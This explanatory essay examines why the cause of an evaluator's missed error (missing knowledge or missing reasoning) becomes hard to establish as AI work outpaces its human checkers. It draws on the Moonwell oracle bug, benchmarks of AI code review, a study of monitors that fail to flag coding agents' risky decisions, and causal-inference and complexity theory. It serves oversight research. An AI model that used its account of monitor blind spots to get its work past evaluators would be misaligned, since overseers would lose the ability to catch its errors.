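# Why the cause of a missed error becomes hard to establish when AI work surpasses its human evaluators

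## How an experiment finds the cause of a missed error

An evaluator is the person or model that judges whether AI work, such as programming, analysis or research, is correct. A missed error is a real error in the work that the evaluator failed to report. Its cause matters to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, because the remedy depends on it. Better documentation or a specialist may help evaluators who lack facts, while those who have the facts but cannot draw the conclusion need more time, a better breakdown of the problem or a stronger reasoner. An experiment can tell these causes apart as long as the experimenter has what the evaluator lacks, but this becomes harder as AI work moves beyond what any human can check.

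In February 2026, a pricing error passed code review at Moonwell, a lending service on public blockchains. Moonwell's borrowers deposit one crypto token as security for a loan in another, and an automatic price source, called an oracle, sets the deposit's value. One of these tokens, cbETH, trades at about 1.12 ether, so its dollar price is that ratio multiplied by the dollar price of ether. A new oracle configuration left out the multiplication, and Moonwell's system priced the token at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. Liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH from borrowers, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of bad debt. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the error arrived in a pull request (a proposed set of code edits) that had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. According to the anonymous account in Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed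 files, human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of governance votes supported it.

Two reviewers' approvals of the same pull request look identical even if the reviewers missed the error for different reasons. One may not have known that this feed quotes cbETH in ether, not dollars. That would be a knowledge gap, in which the evaluator lacks a fact, concept or piece of data needed to see the error. The other may have known this but never followed the number from the feed to the price that borrowers would face. That would be a reasoning gap, in which the evaluator has the needed facts but cannot carry out the inference that exposes the error.

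A knowledge gap can take more than one form. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on AI models that grade other models' work, distinguishes evidence about the outside world that is missing from the supplied text from facts the judging model did not learn in training. Supplying more evidence may not close the gap, because a reviewer can have every relevant file open and still lack the background fact needed to understand them.

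### What a record of misses leaves open

The obvious way to find the cause is to collect missed errors and examine them. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 historical code changes that had left security flaws in projects such as Firefox, OpenSSL and curl, along with the surrounding code. They counted a flaw as found only if the model explained its root cause. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. These misses look like a reasoning gap, since the model had at least flagged the right file.

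One case makes that reading less secure. A nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request's path pointing into memory that curl frees along with the connection. All eight models reported on the file. GLM 5.3 noted that the path pointed into memory belonging to the connection, but concluded that this was a leak and a latent hazard, not a live use of freed memory. The model may not have known when curl frees a connection, or it may have read that code and failed to put the two facts together. The models could open any file in the project, so GLM 5.3 could have learned when the memory is freed, but its written finding does not establish that it did.

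Measuring a model's effort helps only a little in establishing why it missed a flaw. Among targets of similar difficulty, Claude Opus 5.5 did not use significantly more or fewer tokens (units of generated text) on the flaws it missed than on the flaws it found. This is some evidence against the idea that it missed flaws by stopping early. But nobody controlled how much the model reasoned, and using more tokens to defend a wrong diagnosis doesn't make the reasoning deeper.

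Correlations with the type of error have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that the models caught 69.6% of flaws whose explanation involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) reports a similar pattern among human reviewers in the Chromium OS project, who were more likely to identify flaws that required understanding a few lines of context than flaws that required a larger context or running the code. A reviewer who must understand five files needs more facts and a longer chain of inference, so difficulty with either would produce this pattern.

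### The two-by-two design

An attribution experiment changes what the evaluator knows, or how far they can reason, to find why they missed the error. In the supplied-knowledge condition, the evaluator receives the missing facts and nothing else. In the supplied-reasoning condition, the evaluator receives more time, a decomposition of the problem or some other inferential help, but no new facts. Either result needs a control condition, which is the comparison case that shows what would have happened had one gap been absent. (The term is slightly unusual here. In a drug trial the control group goes untreated, whereas for a reviewer who missed the error unaided, the informative comparison is the same review with the fact supplied.)

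Potential-outcome notation, which is standard in causal inference, makes this exact. Let k be 1 if the evaluator has the missing knowledge and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if the evaluator has reasoning help and 0 if not. Then Y(k,r) is 1 if the evaluator catches the error under those conditions and 0 if not. Each pairing of an evaluator with an error has four potential outcomes: Y(0,0), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(1,1). If Y(0,0) = 0 and Y(1,0) = 1, the evaluator misses the error unaided but catches it when given the missing knowledge alone, so the knowledge gap caused the miss in the ordinary counterfactual sense.

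Nobody can observe all four outcomes for one pairing. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012), which extends the potential-outcome framework from single treatments to combinations of several, starts from the fact that each unit's outcome can be observed only for the treatment it received. A reviewer who has learned what the cbETH feed reports cannot then review the code without that knowledge. The experimenter therefore assigns many evaluators at random to the four combinations and compares detection rates between groups.

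Consider an invented example with the following rates.

| | No reasoning help (r = 0) | Reasoning help (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No added knowledge (k = 0)** | 20% | 30% |
| **Missing knowledge supplied (k = 1)** | 60% | 90% |

Starting from the unaided evaluators, knowledge alone adds 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points and reasoning help alone adds 30 − 20 = 10. If the two aids worked independently, both together would add 50 points and bring detection to 70%. Detection in fact reaches 90%. The remaining 20 points are the interaction:

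90 − 60 − 30 + 20 = 20.

Those 20 points appear only when evaluators get both kinds of help, because some of the reasoning help is useless without the knowledge, and some of the knowledge is useless to an evaluator who can't reason from it. The usual way to divide the points between the two causes is to average each cause's effect with and without the other. Knowledge adds 40 points without reasoning help and 90 − 30 = 60 points with it, an average of 50. Reasoning help adds 10 points without the knowledge and 90 − 60 = 30 with it, an average of 20. The averages conveniently sum to the full 70-point improvement, but the equal division of the interaction comes from the averaging and not from any fact about the evaluators.

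Statisticians call these averages main effects. Dasgupta and colleagues define a main effect as the difference between the average outcomes at a factor's high and low levels, which gives the same 50 and 20. They halve the interaction by convention, so the 20 points above would be 10 in their scaling. The definitions also work for yes-or-no outcomes. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) applies them to 96 lawyers, each with eight potential outcomes, to measure the effect of signalling a client's race.

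The rates describe a population and do not fully determine the cause of each miss within it. If no aid ever makes an evaluator worse, then of every 100 pairings in the example, 20 lead to detection without any aid and 10 end in a miss whichever aids the evaluator receives. The other 70 could consist of 40 that need only the knowledge, 10 that need only the reasoning help and 20 that need both. They could also consist of 30 that need only the knowledge, 30 that need both and 10 for which either aid would do, with none that need only the reasoning help. Both mixtures produce exactly the rates in the table. The interaction is the number of pairings that need both aids minus the number for which either suffices, and the experiment measures only that difference.

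Interactions also take more evaluators to measure precisely than averaged effects do. With 100 evaluators in each of the four groups, the variance formula in Dasgupta and colleagues gives each averaged effect a standard error of about 4 points (omitting a term that no experiment can estimate and that could only reduce the error). The 20-point interaction has a standard error of about 8 points, so its 95% interval would run from roughly 4 to 36 points. An experimenter could therefore be confident that knowledge matters but have little idea how much its effect depends on reasoning.

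The framework also assumes that an aid has no hidden versions, meaning that all aids with the same label give the same kind of help. This assumption is easy to violate in practice. A worked breakdown of the Moonwell price calculation that mentions the feed's unit would supply a fact, even if it were labeled a reasoning aid. Hints about the error cause a similar problem. According to Rekt, the developer Mikko Ohtamaa later gave Claude the faulty pull request and asked it which oracle address was incorrect and why this made the ETH rate wrong. That prompt reveals that an error exists and roughly where to look, so a correct answer would not show what the original reviewers lacked.

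Experimenters can still learn from telling reviewers that a flaw exists if they treat this as a separate condition. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which developers reviewed code containing a common security flaw, then reviewed it again after being told that a vulnerability was present. This prompt had an effect, but many participants still could not find the flaw when the code did not display a traditional attack scenario. Making such a scenario visible helped greatly. Inattention to security therefore cannot fully explain why those participants missed the flaw. It is less clear whether the visible scenario supplied a fact about how attacks work or spared the reader an inference.

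### What the experimenter must already hold

The design needs an answer key, meaning a trusted verdict on whether the work contains an error, and where. Without one, nobody can score Y as 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues built theirs mostly by running the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after a repair, and requiring the failure to appear only in the second version. Mechanical checks of this kind settled 217 of the 265 cases, and people judged the other 48. The key also had to record the mechanism of each flaw. If it had recorded only the location, the 68% of misses in which a model blamed the wrong mechanism in the right file would have counted as detections.

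The experimenter also has to give the reviewer the missing knowledge without giving away the verdict. This is simple enough for Moonwell, because a reviewer who is told that the feed quotes cbETH in ether still has to notice what follows. It is harder for a flaw that Yang and colleagues describe in Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code. There, a changed function expects one kind of table index, while an unchanged caller still supplies another. An experimenter who states both conventions side by side has nearly stated the error. When an AI derived the missing fact itself, giving the reviewer that fact may also give them the reasoning.

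Finally, the experimenter needs deeper reasoning than the evaluator's own. Extra time is the easiest thing to provide, but it tests only what the same evaluator can do with more of it. If a reviewer fails after another hour, a reasoning gap may well remain. For hard errors, r = 1 is meaningful only if some person, model or procedure reasons better than the evaluator. Substituting a stronger model for the evaluator does not fully isolate reasoning. Under the same software and effort setting, GPT-6 sol found 58 of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. But the newer model may know more as well as reason better, so the substitution can change k and r together. Sandwiching tests oversight with a model that is better than the evaluators but worse than available experts. Researchers who use it choose tasks on which someone can still provide all three ingredients.

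### Failures sorted by the evidence in view

A recent study of AI monitors had these ingredients to hand and used most of them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models could review the work of coding agents (AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own) and pick out decisions that a user ought to verify. The monitor is the evaluator here. Sun and colleagues built their answer key by planting most of the decisions themselves:

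- In SpecGAP, they deleted 484 requirements from the documents of 100 software tasks, and the monitor had to notice which consequential behaviours in the code the documents no longer specified.
- In SilentSwap, they made 500 substitutions in the code of 100 tasks, such as replacing an exact-match score with a looser similarity score. Each substitution left the existing tests passing and failed a new test written to expose it.
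- In FeedbackTrace, they took 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and cut each one off before the user objected to something. The later objection defined what the monitor should have raised.

Human reviewers checked the key twice and reached final agreement on 447 of the 484 deletions, 468 of the 500 substitutions and 93 of the 100 sessions. The failure analysis includes all the deletions, substitutions and sessions, so a small share of the failures it counts may come from disputed items.

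The key also identifies the evidence needed for each item, down to the relevant code or events, so the missing knowledge can be given to a monitor. The people who built and checked a substitution understood what it did and had an input that exposed it. They could have guided a monitor through the deeper reasoning step by step, but the study did not use such guidance.

Sun and colleagues then examined failures by three monitors that worked from a graph organising the evidence by behaviour. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, separately scored the monitors' answers. For each failure, the researchers checked what the monitor had received and identified the earliest stage that went wrong: the monitor never received a required file, received a view of the file that lacked the relevant content, or had the reference evidence in view and still failed. For SilentSwap, only failures to locate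 the change are included. Under GLM-5.2's scoring, the counts were as follows:

| Component | Monitor | Failures | File missing | Content missing | Evidence in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | GPT-5.6 Luna | 362 | 31 | 37 | 294 (81.2%) |
| SpecGAP | Kimi K3 | 258 | 31 | 31 | 196 (76.0%) |
| SpecGAP | GLM-5.3 | 273 | 29 | 42 | 202 (74.0%) |
| SilentSwap | GPT-5.6 Luna | 221 | 19 | 32 | 170 (76.9%) |
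| SilentSwap | Kimi K3 | 139 | 11 | 26 | 102 (73.4%) |
| SilentSwap | GLM-5.3 | 111 | 7 | 27 | 77 (69.4%) |
| FeedbackTrace | GPT-5.6 Luna | 59 | n/a | 0 | 59 (100%) |
| FeedbackTrace | Kimi K3 | 57 | n/a | 0 | 57 (100%) |
| FeedbackTrace | GLM-5.3 | 55 | n/a | 0 | 55 (100%) |

In total, the monitors had the evidence in view in 1,212 of 1,535 failures (79%). The share is similar using Qwen3.7-Max's scores, at 1,296 of 1,622 (80%), which is reassuring because GLM-5.2 and one of the monitors come from the same model family. The FeedbackTrace figures partly reflect the experiment's design, since the monitor there works from the session history and has no files to select.

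About four-fifths of the failures occurred with the evidence in view, but the counts do not establish that reasoning gaps caused them. Such a failure shows that Y(1,0) = 0 for that evidence. The monitor may still have lacked background knowledge that no file contained, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poor presentation of the evidence may be to blame. The cause of the other fifth is just as uncertain, because the earliest-stage rule attributes a failure to missing evidence whenever the monitor never saw the right file, even though it might also have failed with the file open. Supplying the missing evidence could therefore prevent at most 323 of the 1,535 failures. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on SpecGAP suggest that the number is probably lower. It succeeded on 122 items and failed on 294 with the evidence in view, so even if every success also had the evidence in view, its detection rate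 in that condition was no higher than 29%.

No one assigned the evidence at random, either. On the code-based components, the monitor chose which files to inspect, and it may have made its worst choices on the items that were hardest for other reasons. Sun and colleagues did run a controlled comparison between monitors given the raw material and monitors given the organised graph. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SilentSwap, the graph raised the score for locating the altered code from 0.428 to 0.570 but left the score for understanding the alteration at 0.598. A monitor can evidently get better at finding the evidence without getting better at understanding it, though the graph changes both which evidence a monitor reads and how easily it can reason about that evidence.

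Sun and colleagues propose a future experiment that holds the evidence fixed while separately varying its organisation and the monitor's reasoning procedure. If the evidence were supplied in every run, the experiment would compare Y(1,0) with Y(1,1). Repeating it with the evidence withheld would measure Y(0,0) and Y(0,1).

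## Why knowledge an AI derived for itself merges the two causes

Moonwell's reviewers had to be told or look up that the price feed quotes cbETH in ether, because they could not have worked it out by thinking harder about the new configuration. Facts like this keep the supplied-knowledge and supplied-reasoning conditions distinct. Self-derived knowledge, meaning knowledge that an AI worked out itself and that no human yet holds, can often be reached by reasoning alone. If the AI deduced a fact from premises that everyone has, an evaluator with enough time could deduce it too.

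This creates two problems. First, the causes of a missed error can coincide, so that supplying either the fact or the reasoning would repair the miss. This problem depends on how the work of checking divides and would remain even if experts were plentiful. Second, even where the causes differ, there may be no human available who can supply either the fact or the reasoning. The argument for both problems draws on epistemic logic, the theory of computation and causal inference, and none of the works discussed below states it in full.

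### Facts that store reasoning

Suppose an AI's report relies on the claim that 1591 is a prime number. The claim is false, since 1591 = 43 × 37, but an evaluator with only half a minute lets it pass. If given the two factors, the evaluator would catch the error with one multiplication. With a few more minutes and no new facts, the evaluator could divide 1591 by each prime in turn and reach 37 on the twelfth try. Either remedy works because the divisions produce the same factors the evaluator could have been given. The number comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Aaronson (2011) quotes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* on the related puzzle of whether someone who can easily confirm the product but can't find the factors knows what the factors are.

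The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose a full check of some AI work takes 100 hours: 95 to derive a lemma (an intermediate result) and 5 to apply it and expose the error. The evaluator has 10 hours and misses the error. Given the lemma, the evaluator could find the error in the time available. Given 90 more hours instead, the evaluator could derive the lemma and then find the error. An experimenter who tries only the lemma will conclude that the evaluator lacked only a fact, and one who tries only the extra time will conclude that the evaluator lacked only reasoning.

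The lemma helps only because it saves 95 hours. An evaluator with 100 hours who received the lemma but lost 95 of those hours would be no better off.

If deriving the lemma takes 40 hours and applying it takes 60, the two causes can be told apart again. An evaluator with 10 hours fails even with the lemma but succeeds with 90 more hours. In general, let d be the hours needed to derive the lemma, a the hours needed to apply it, b the evaluator's budget and t the extra time offered. The lemma alone is enough if a ≤ b, and the extra time alone is enough if d + a ≤ b + t. The causes coincide when both conditions hold, as they would here for an evaluator with 60 hours.

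The amount of extra time offered also matters. In the table below, the evaluator's budget stays at 10 hours, and only the split and the extra time change.

| Hours to derive / apply | Extra time | Lemma alone | Extra time alone | Both | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 90 hours | Caught | Caught | Caught | Either gap |
| 95 / 5 | 50 hours | Caught | Missed | Caught | Knowledge gap |
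| 40 / 60 | 90 hours | Missed | Caught | Caught | Reasoning gap |
| 40 / 60 | 50 hours | Missed | Missed | Caught | Both gaps together |

The second row looks like a pure knowledge gap only because the experimenter stopped at 50 extra hours. Offering enough time would turn the second row into the first when the fact follows from premises the evaluator already has, but no amount of time would do so for the unit of the cbETH feed.

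### Counting causes when either remedy works

In the first row of the table, both gaps pass the ordinary counterfactual test for a cause, because the evaluator would have caught the error with either the lemma or the time. The miss required both gaps, just as a fire requires both fuel and oxygen and removing either prevents it. But the test can't be used to divide the miss between the gaps, because each accounts for all of it and the shares add up to 200%.

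In the last row they add up to zero. Neither aid would have helped by itself, so neither gap passes the test. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has two causes, each sufficient without the other. A usual example is two fires that meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Here the missing lemma and the missing time were each enough to ensure a miss. In the first row, the successful check can be overdetermined, because an evaluator with both the lemma and 90 extra hours catches the error and would still catch it after losing either one.

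A complete experiment can distinguish these rows. The interaction, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the first row and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the last. The averaged effects can't distinguish them, because each cause's averaged effect is half of the improvement in both rows.

The comparison with the two fires is also limited, because the fires are separate events with separate histories. The lemma and the extra hours are more like a single route to the answer, and they differ only in whether the evaluator or somebody else does the first 95 hours of work.

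### Knowing the premises and knowing what follows

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has had difficulty representing this distinction for decades. In its standard models, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. Anything that follows logically from what the agent knows is also true in all of those situations, so the agent knows that too. This is the problem of logical omniscience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes as the principal complaint against the approach. An evaluator in such a model who knew the premises would also know the lemma and see the error. Reasoning gaps could not exist, so every missed error would come from a missing premise.

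The logician Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* that real people aren't like this. Someone who knows p may fail to see that p entails q, particularly if the statements are complicated. One later repair separates implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what the agent knows, from explicit knowledge, which is the part the agent is aware of. The evaluator had the lemma implicitly but not explicitly, so the same miss is a reasoning gap if implicit knowledge counts as having the lemma and a knowledge gap if only explicit knowledge does.

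Logicians have not settled on one solution. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four and finds that they can express the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still treats the problem as one of balancing an idealised agent against a realistic one, and extends it to the logic of ignorance.

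Another approach sorts an agent's beliefs into levels, where a higher level roughly means deeper reasoning. An evaluator may lack a lemma at one level and have it a few levels up, so whether a fact is missing depends on how much reasoning the experimenter allows. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) shows that working out what such an agent believes is tractable if the level is fixed, but PSPACE-complete if the level is part of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. A fast general method for finding how much reasoning separates an evaluator from a given fact is therefore unlikely to exist.

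Aaronson makes the related point that no sharp line divides the facts people know right away from those they could know after significant thought. His example of the number 432,150 shows that people can also come to know a fact by noticing a detail, without more time. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but anyone who notices that this one ends in 0 knows immediately that it is. A hint to look at the last digit is hard to classify because it states nothing the evaluator couldn't see, but does more than give them time.

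### Trading time for information

The physicist Charles Bennett found a way to measure stored reasoning, called logical depth. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), he equated the value of a message with the work its sender plausibly did and its receiver need not repeat. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) defines the depth of a string of symbols as the time a standard universal computer needs to produce the string from a program no more than b bits longer than the shortest one, where b is a small allowance. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it and printing it outright is fast. Deep strings have short programs that take a long time to run.

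A related measure, computational depth, gives the rate of exchange between facts and time:

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x).

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that does so within t steps. The difference is the number of extra bits of help a computer needs when its time is limited. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts an example that the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1. That phrase identifies the number completely, but computing its digits requires factoring a 41-digit number. (Current software does this quickly, so a modern version of the example would need a much larger number.) The factor has at most 128 binary digits, because 257 also divides 2^136 + 1, so a 128-bit hint can replace the factorisation.

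Bennett also proved what he called a slow-growth law. In an abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he states that no deterministic process can quickly make a deep object from shallow ones, and that a process involving chance is unlikely to do so. If an evaluator with only shallow materials can reach a deep lemma in an hour when given a breakdown of the problem, the breakdown must itself be deep, which means that it already contains much of the AI's work. Providing it is then closer to supplying a fact than the term "reasoning aid" suggests. Extra time supplies none of the AI's work, but a deep enough lemma would take impractically long to reach. The law applies to idealised computers, and no procedure can calculate depth in general, so experimenters have a reason to suspect a very effective hint but no way to measure its depth.

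Recent work extends the idea to observers with limited computing power. Classical measures of information imply that deterministic processing can't meaningfully add any. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside data, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observe. They resolve the tension by making information depend on the observer. Take every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within T steps, and find the program P that minimises

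|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes their sum, and it measures the structure that an observer with T steps can extract. The second term measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret seed of k bits into a longer output of n bits, is an extreme case of the exchange. An observer with unlimited time can try every seed, so to them the output holds only about k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer whose time grows only polynomially with the seed's length, the output holds nearly n bits of unpredictable information and almost no structure to learn. Telling this observer the seed removes the difficulty immediately. Trying up to 2^k seeds would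 too, but nobody could finish that search for a 256-bit seed.

Epiplexity also has a conditional form, close to the supplied-knowledge condition, in which the observer first receives some string. In *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), that string is the code of a market simulator. A risk model can learn a good deal about crises from simulated prices, but if it also receives the code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply. The unpredictable information in X and Y together, minus that in X, generally differs from what remains in Y once the observer has X. An analyst therefore can't assume that the information a fact saves and the information still missing will add up to the original total. This work studies datasets, not evaluators, so it supports the general exchange between facts and computation but doesn't establish the cause of any particular miss.

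### When nobody can supply either aid

In the 40/60 example with 90 extra hours, the evaluator clearly has a reasoning gap. An experimenter still needs the lemma to run one condition and 90 hours of competent work to run the other. At this scale, they could hire a specialist for a few weeks. But suppose deriving the lemma takes 400,000 hours and applying it takes 600,000. Together, that is 500 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. If only an AI has done this work, and people cannot divide it among themselves, then no human can supply either the lemma or the reasoning.

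The missing knowledge can be unavailable without the two causes coinciding, and vice versa. The causes coincide for 1591, although anyone with a calculator can supply the factors. In the enlarged 40/60 example, nobody can supply the missing knowledge, yet the causes differ. Knowledge may also be unavailable only temporarily, since a mathematician may find a shorter derivation next year.

The damage is clearest in the invented example of the previous section, where unaided evaluators caught 20% of errors and evaluators with both kinds of help caught 90%. Suppose that the only available aid is the AI's complete explanation, which delivers facts and reasoning in one package, and that the experimenter somehow has an answer key with which to score the results. The experimenter then observes the 20% and the 90% but neither of the middle cells. Let p be the unknown detection rate with knowledge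 alone, and q the unknown rate with reasoning help alone. If aid never hurts, each could lie anywhere between 20 and 90. The averaged effect of knowledge is

½[(p − 20) + (90 − q)] = 35 + ½(p − q),

and reasoning help accounts for the rest of the 70 points. If p = 90 and q = 20, knowledge accounts for all 70. If p = 20 and q = 90, it accounts for none. Every division in between fits the two observed rates equally well. (If aid sometimes hurts, p and q can fall outside this range, and one cause's share can even exceed 70.)

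The interaction is just as uncertain, since it equals 110 − p − q and can be anything from −70 to 70. If p and q are both 90, either aid alone would repair every repairable miss, as in the 95/5 example. If both are 20, every repairable miss would need both aids. The averaged effects are 35 and 35 in both cases, so even an analyst who learned that the causes deserved equal shares would not know which case applied.

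The causal inference requirement that fails here is positivity, or overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving each treatment the analyst wants to compare. In symbols, P(K = k, R = r | X = x) > 0 for each combination of aids k and r and each kind of case x. For errors that depend on self-derived knowledge, this probability is zero in the middle cells. Recruiting more evaluators would narrow the uncertainty around the 20% and the 90% but would not fill the empty cells. An analyst can fill them by extrapolating from errors that experts do understand, but the answer then depends on assuming that the two sorts of error behave alike.

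*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) presents a theory of evaluation that doesn't support the coincidence argument, although it appears to. The theory describes an evaluator by the inputs that it can tell apart. For example, a judge that reads only the final answers of worked solutions can't distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer. Mahran proves that such limits restrict what any test can certify. However, a system that can copy a text word for word counts as distinguishing it from every other text, regardless of what the system understands. A reviewer who can reproduce both the correct and the faulty version of a proof therefore distinguishes them as well as the theory requires, but may still miss the error. For this reviewer, a knowledge gap or a reasoning gap would arise in computing the right response, and the theory deliberately leaves out whether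 an agent can do that.

Mahran's theory is more useful on absence. He argues that certifying an evaluator requires a sharper evaluator, whose own adequacy nobody has certified. He also argues that when cases look identical to the supervised party, it can't verify that its supervisor answers them correctly. Similarly, an evaluator may be unable to confirm that a helper has what they lack, which is one reason an AI can't simply take the missing expert's place.

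### Where the AI's knowledge came from

How far the two causes coincide depends on how the AI got its knowledge. The argument is strongest for knowledge that the AI deduced from public premises, such as a lemma, a factorisation or the winner of a board game under perfect play. The evaluator has the same premises, and they determine the answer, so the evaluator could in principle reach the same fact with more reasoning.

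The two causes don't coincide when the AI induced its knowledge from data that no human can access, such as measurements from an instrument only the AI can read. An evaluator can't work out those measurements by thinking, so one who misses an error for lack of them has a knowledge gap, although this may be impossible to demonstrate because no human has the measurements. The experimenter would also have to decide whether the missing knowledge is the raw measurements, in which the evaluator would still have to find the pattern, or the pattern itself.

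Sometimes humans have the data but can't process it. A regularity that an AI found in billions of public records resembles the lemma because it condenses work on material available to anyone. The resemblance is incomplete because data rarely determine a conclusion the way premises determine a theorem, and two careful analysts can find different patterns in the same records. Even with unlimited time, an evaluator might find a reasonable regularity that doesn't expose the error.

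Deduction and induction can also be hard to separate. In Conway's Game of Life, simple public rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid exactly, whereas a limited observer does better to learn what kinds of object emerge and how they move. The rules determine these patterns too, so an AI that discovered one by experiment would have induced something that humans could, in principle, deduce.

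Tacit knowledge in a network's weights raises a different difficulty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned from the rules and games against itself, without any human games. The rules and the training algorithm are short, but the trained network is large and plays better than any human. Its judgment of a position may not correspond to any sentence that someone could give an evaluator. This fits Aaronson's suggestion that much of what people call knowledge is knowing how to do something. On this view, knowing Spanish means having an internal procedure that can answer a very large set of questions in a reasonable time.

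The supplied-knowledge condition is of little use in such a case. An experimenter could give the evaluator the network itself, but then the network would be doing the evaluating. Giving the evaluator the network's assessment of the disputed move would give away the answer. Saying that the two causes coincide here would be a stretch, because the network's knowledge and its ability to compute were never separate. If researchers can extract part of what the weights encode and state it as a rule, they can give that part to evaluators like any other fact.

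### Cheap checks, bare facts and untestable answers

Checking an answer can take far less time than finding it, which is probably the most serious difficulty for the argument. Multiplying 43 by 37 to check that they are factors of 1,591 takes seconds. In the 95/5 example, the AI might supply the lemma and a proof that takes 2 hours to check. The evaluator would then need 2 + 5 = 7 of their 10 hours and would catch the error. The knowledge would also no longer be absent, because a human would have the lemma. In fields with formal proof checking, a machine can do the 2-hour check.

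This reduces the number of cases to which the argument applies, but the argument still holds for the rest. Another 90 hours would also have exposed the error, so even if supplying the missing lemma is quicker and therefore the better remedy next time, its absence may not have been the only cause. In extreme cases, the slower remedy is impossible in practice. Aaronson notes that people may not know the factors of a large number because no fast method exists, and not because they are ignorant of one. If enough reasoning would take longer than anyone will ever have, it is sensible to call the miss a knowledge gap, as long as we remember that the label depends on the time limit.

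Some facts also have no known short check. In chess on an n × n board, for example, the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a position is won. An evaluator who is told only that White can force a win has to take it on trust.

That leads to a second objection, that being given a fact differs from having grounds to believe it. In the first version of the 95/5 example, the evaluator could use the lemma in 5 hours only because they accepted it without question. If checking its proof takes 8 hours, a cautious evaluator needs 13 and misses the error, while a trusting one catches it in 5, so the experiment would partly measure trust. An expert experimenter's word can serve as grounds, but no human can vouch for knowledge an AI derived for itself. The evaluator must then rely on an AI, perhaps the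 one whose work they are judging, and a false lemma could lead them to reject a correct result. Adding a proof avoids this, but the supplied-knowledge condition then also includes reasoning.

The objection does show that the two aids leave evaluators in different states. Someone who spent 95 hours deriving the lemma understands why it holds and might catch a second error that depends on a step in the middle of the proof, which someone who was only given the lemma would probably miss. The causes coincide only for the original miss, and an experimenter who had both aids could use a second error to tell the two evaluators apart.

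Finally, an untestable counterfactual may still have a true answer. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. Aaronson discusses the next prime after it, which exists and could be found by a program, though nobody knew its digits. Similarly, the enlarged 40/60 example has a definite cause even if no experiment can reveal it. Coincidence doesn't make the truth indefinite either, since "either aid would have been enough" is a clear answer. Tacit knowledge may be the exception. To ask what an evaluator would have done with the missing knowledge alone, one must specify how they would be given it, and there may be no single way to give someone a network's judgment of a chess position.

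## Where answer keys and expert review already fail

An attribution experiment can fail long before an AI's work would take people 500 years to check. The experiment requires an answer key, the missing knowledge and deeper reasoning. On tests with prepared answers, the key has been the first of these to fail, mostly because the people who wrote it made ordinary mistakes. New mathematics comes with no key, and experts have been slow to provide one because they have too many proofs to read and cannot understand some of them. A computer has confirmed the logic of one very long proof, but the experts who reviewed the result do not claim to fully understand it.

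### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of exceptionally difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2026, Epoch AI used AI to help review the whole set. In May, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. It promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

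The wiki systems-analysis.ru breaks this figure down into 135 problems that Epoch AI corrected and 12 that it removed, out of the original 350. Faults were about as common among the 50 hardest problems (38%) as among the other 300 (43%), but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in the hardest group and only 5 of the 128 in the rest. Harder problems may also be harder to repair, although these numbers are small and the wiki does not give the reasons for each removal.

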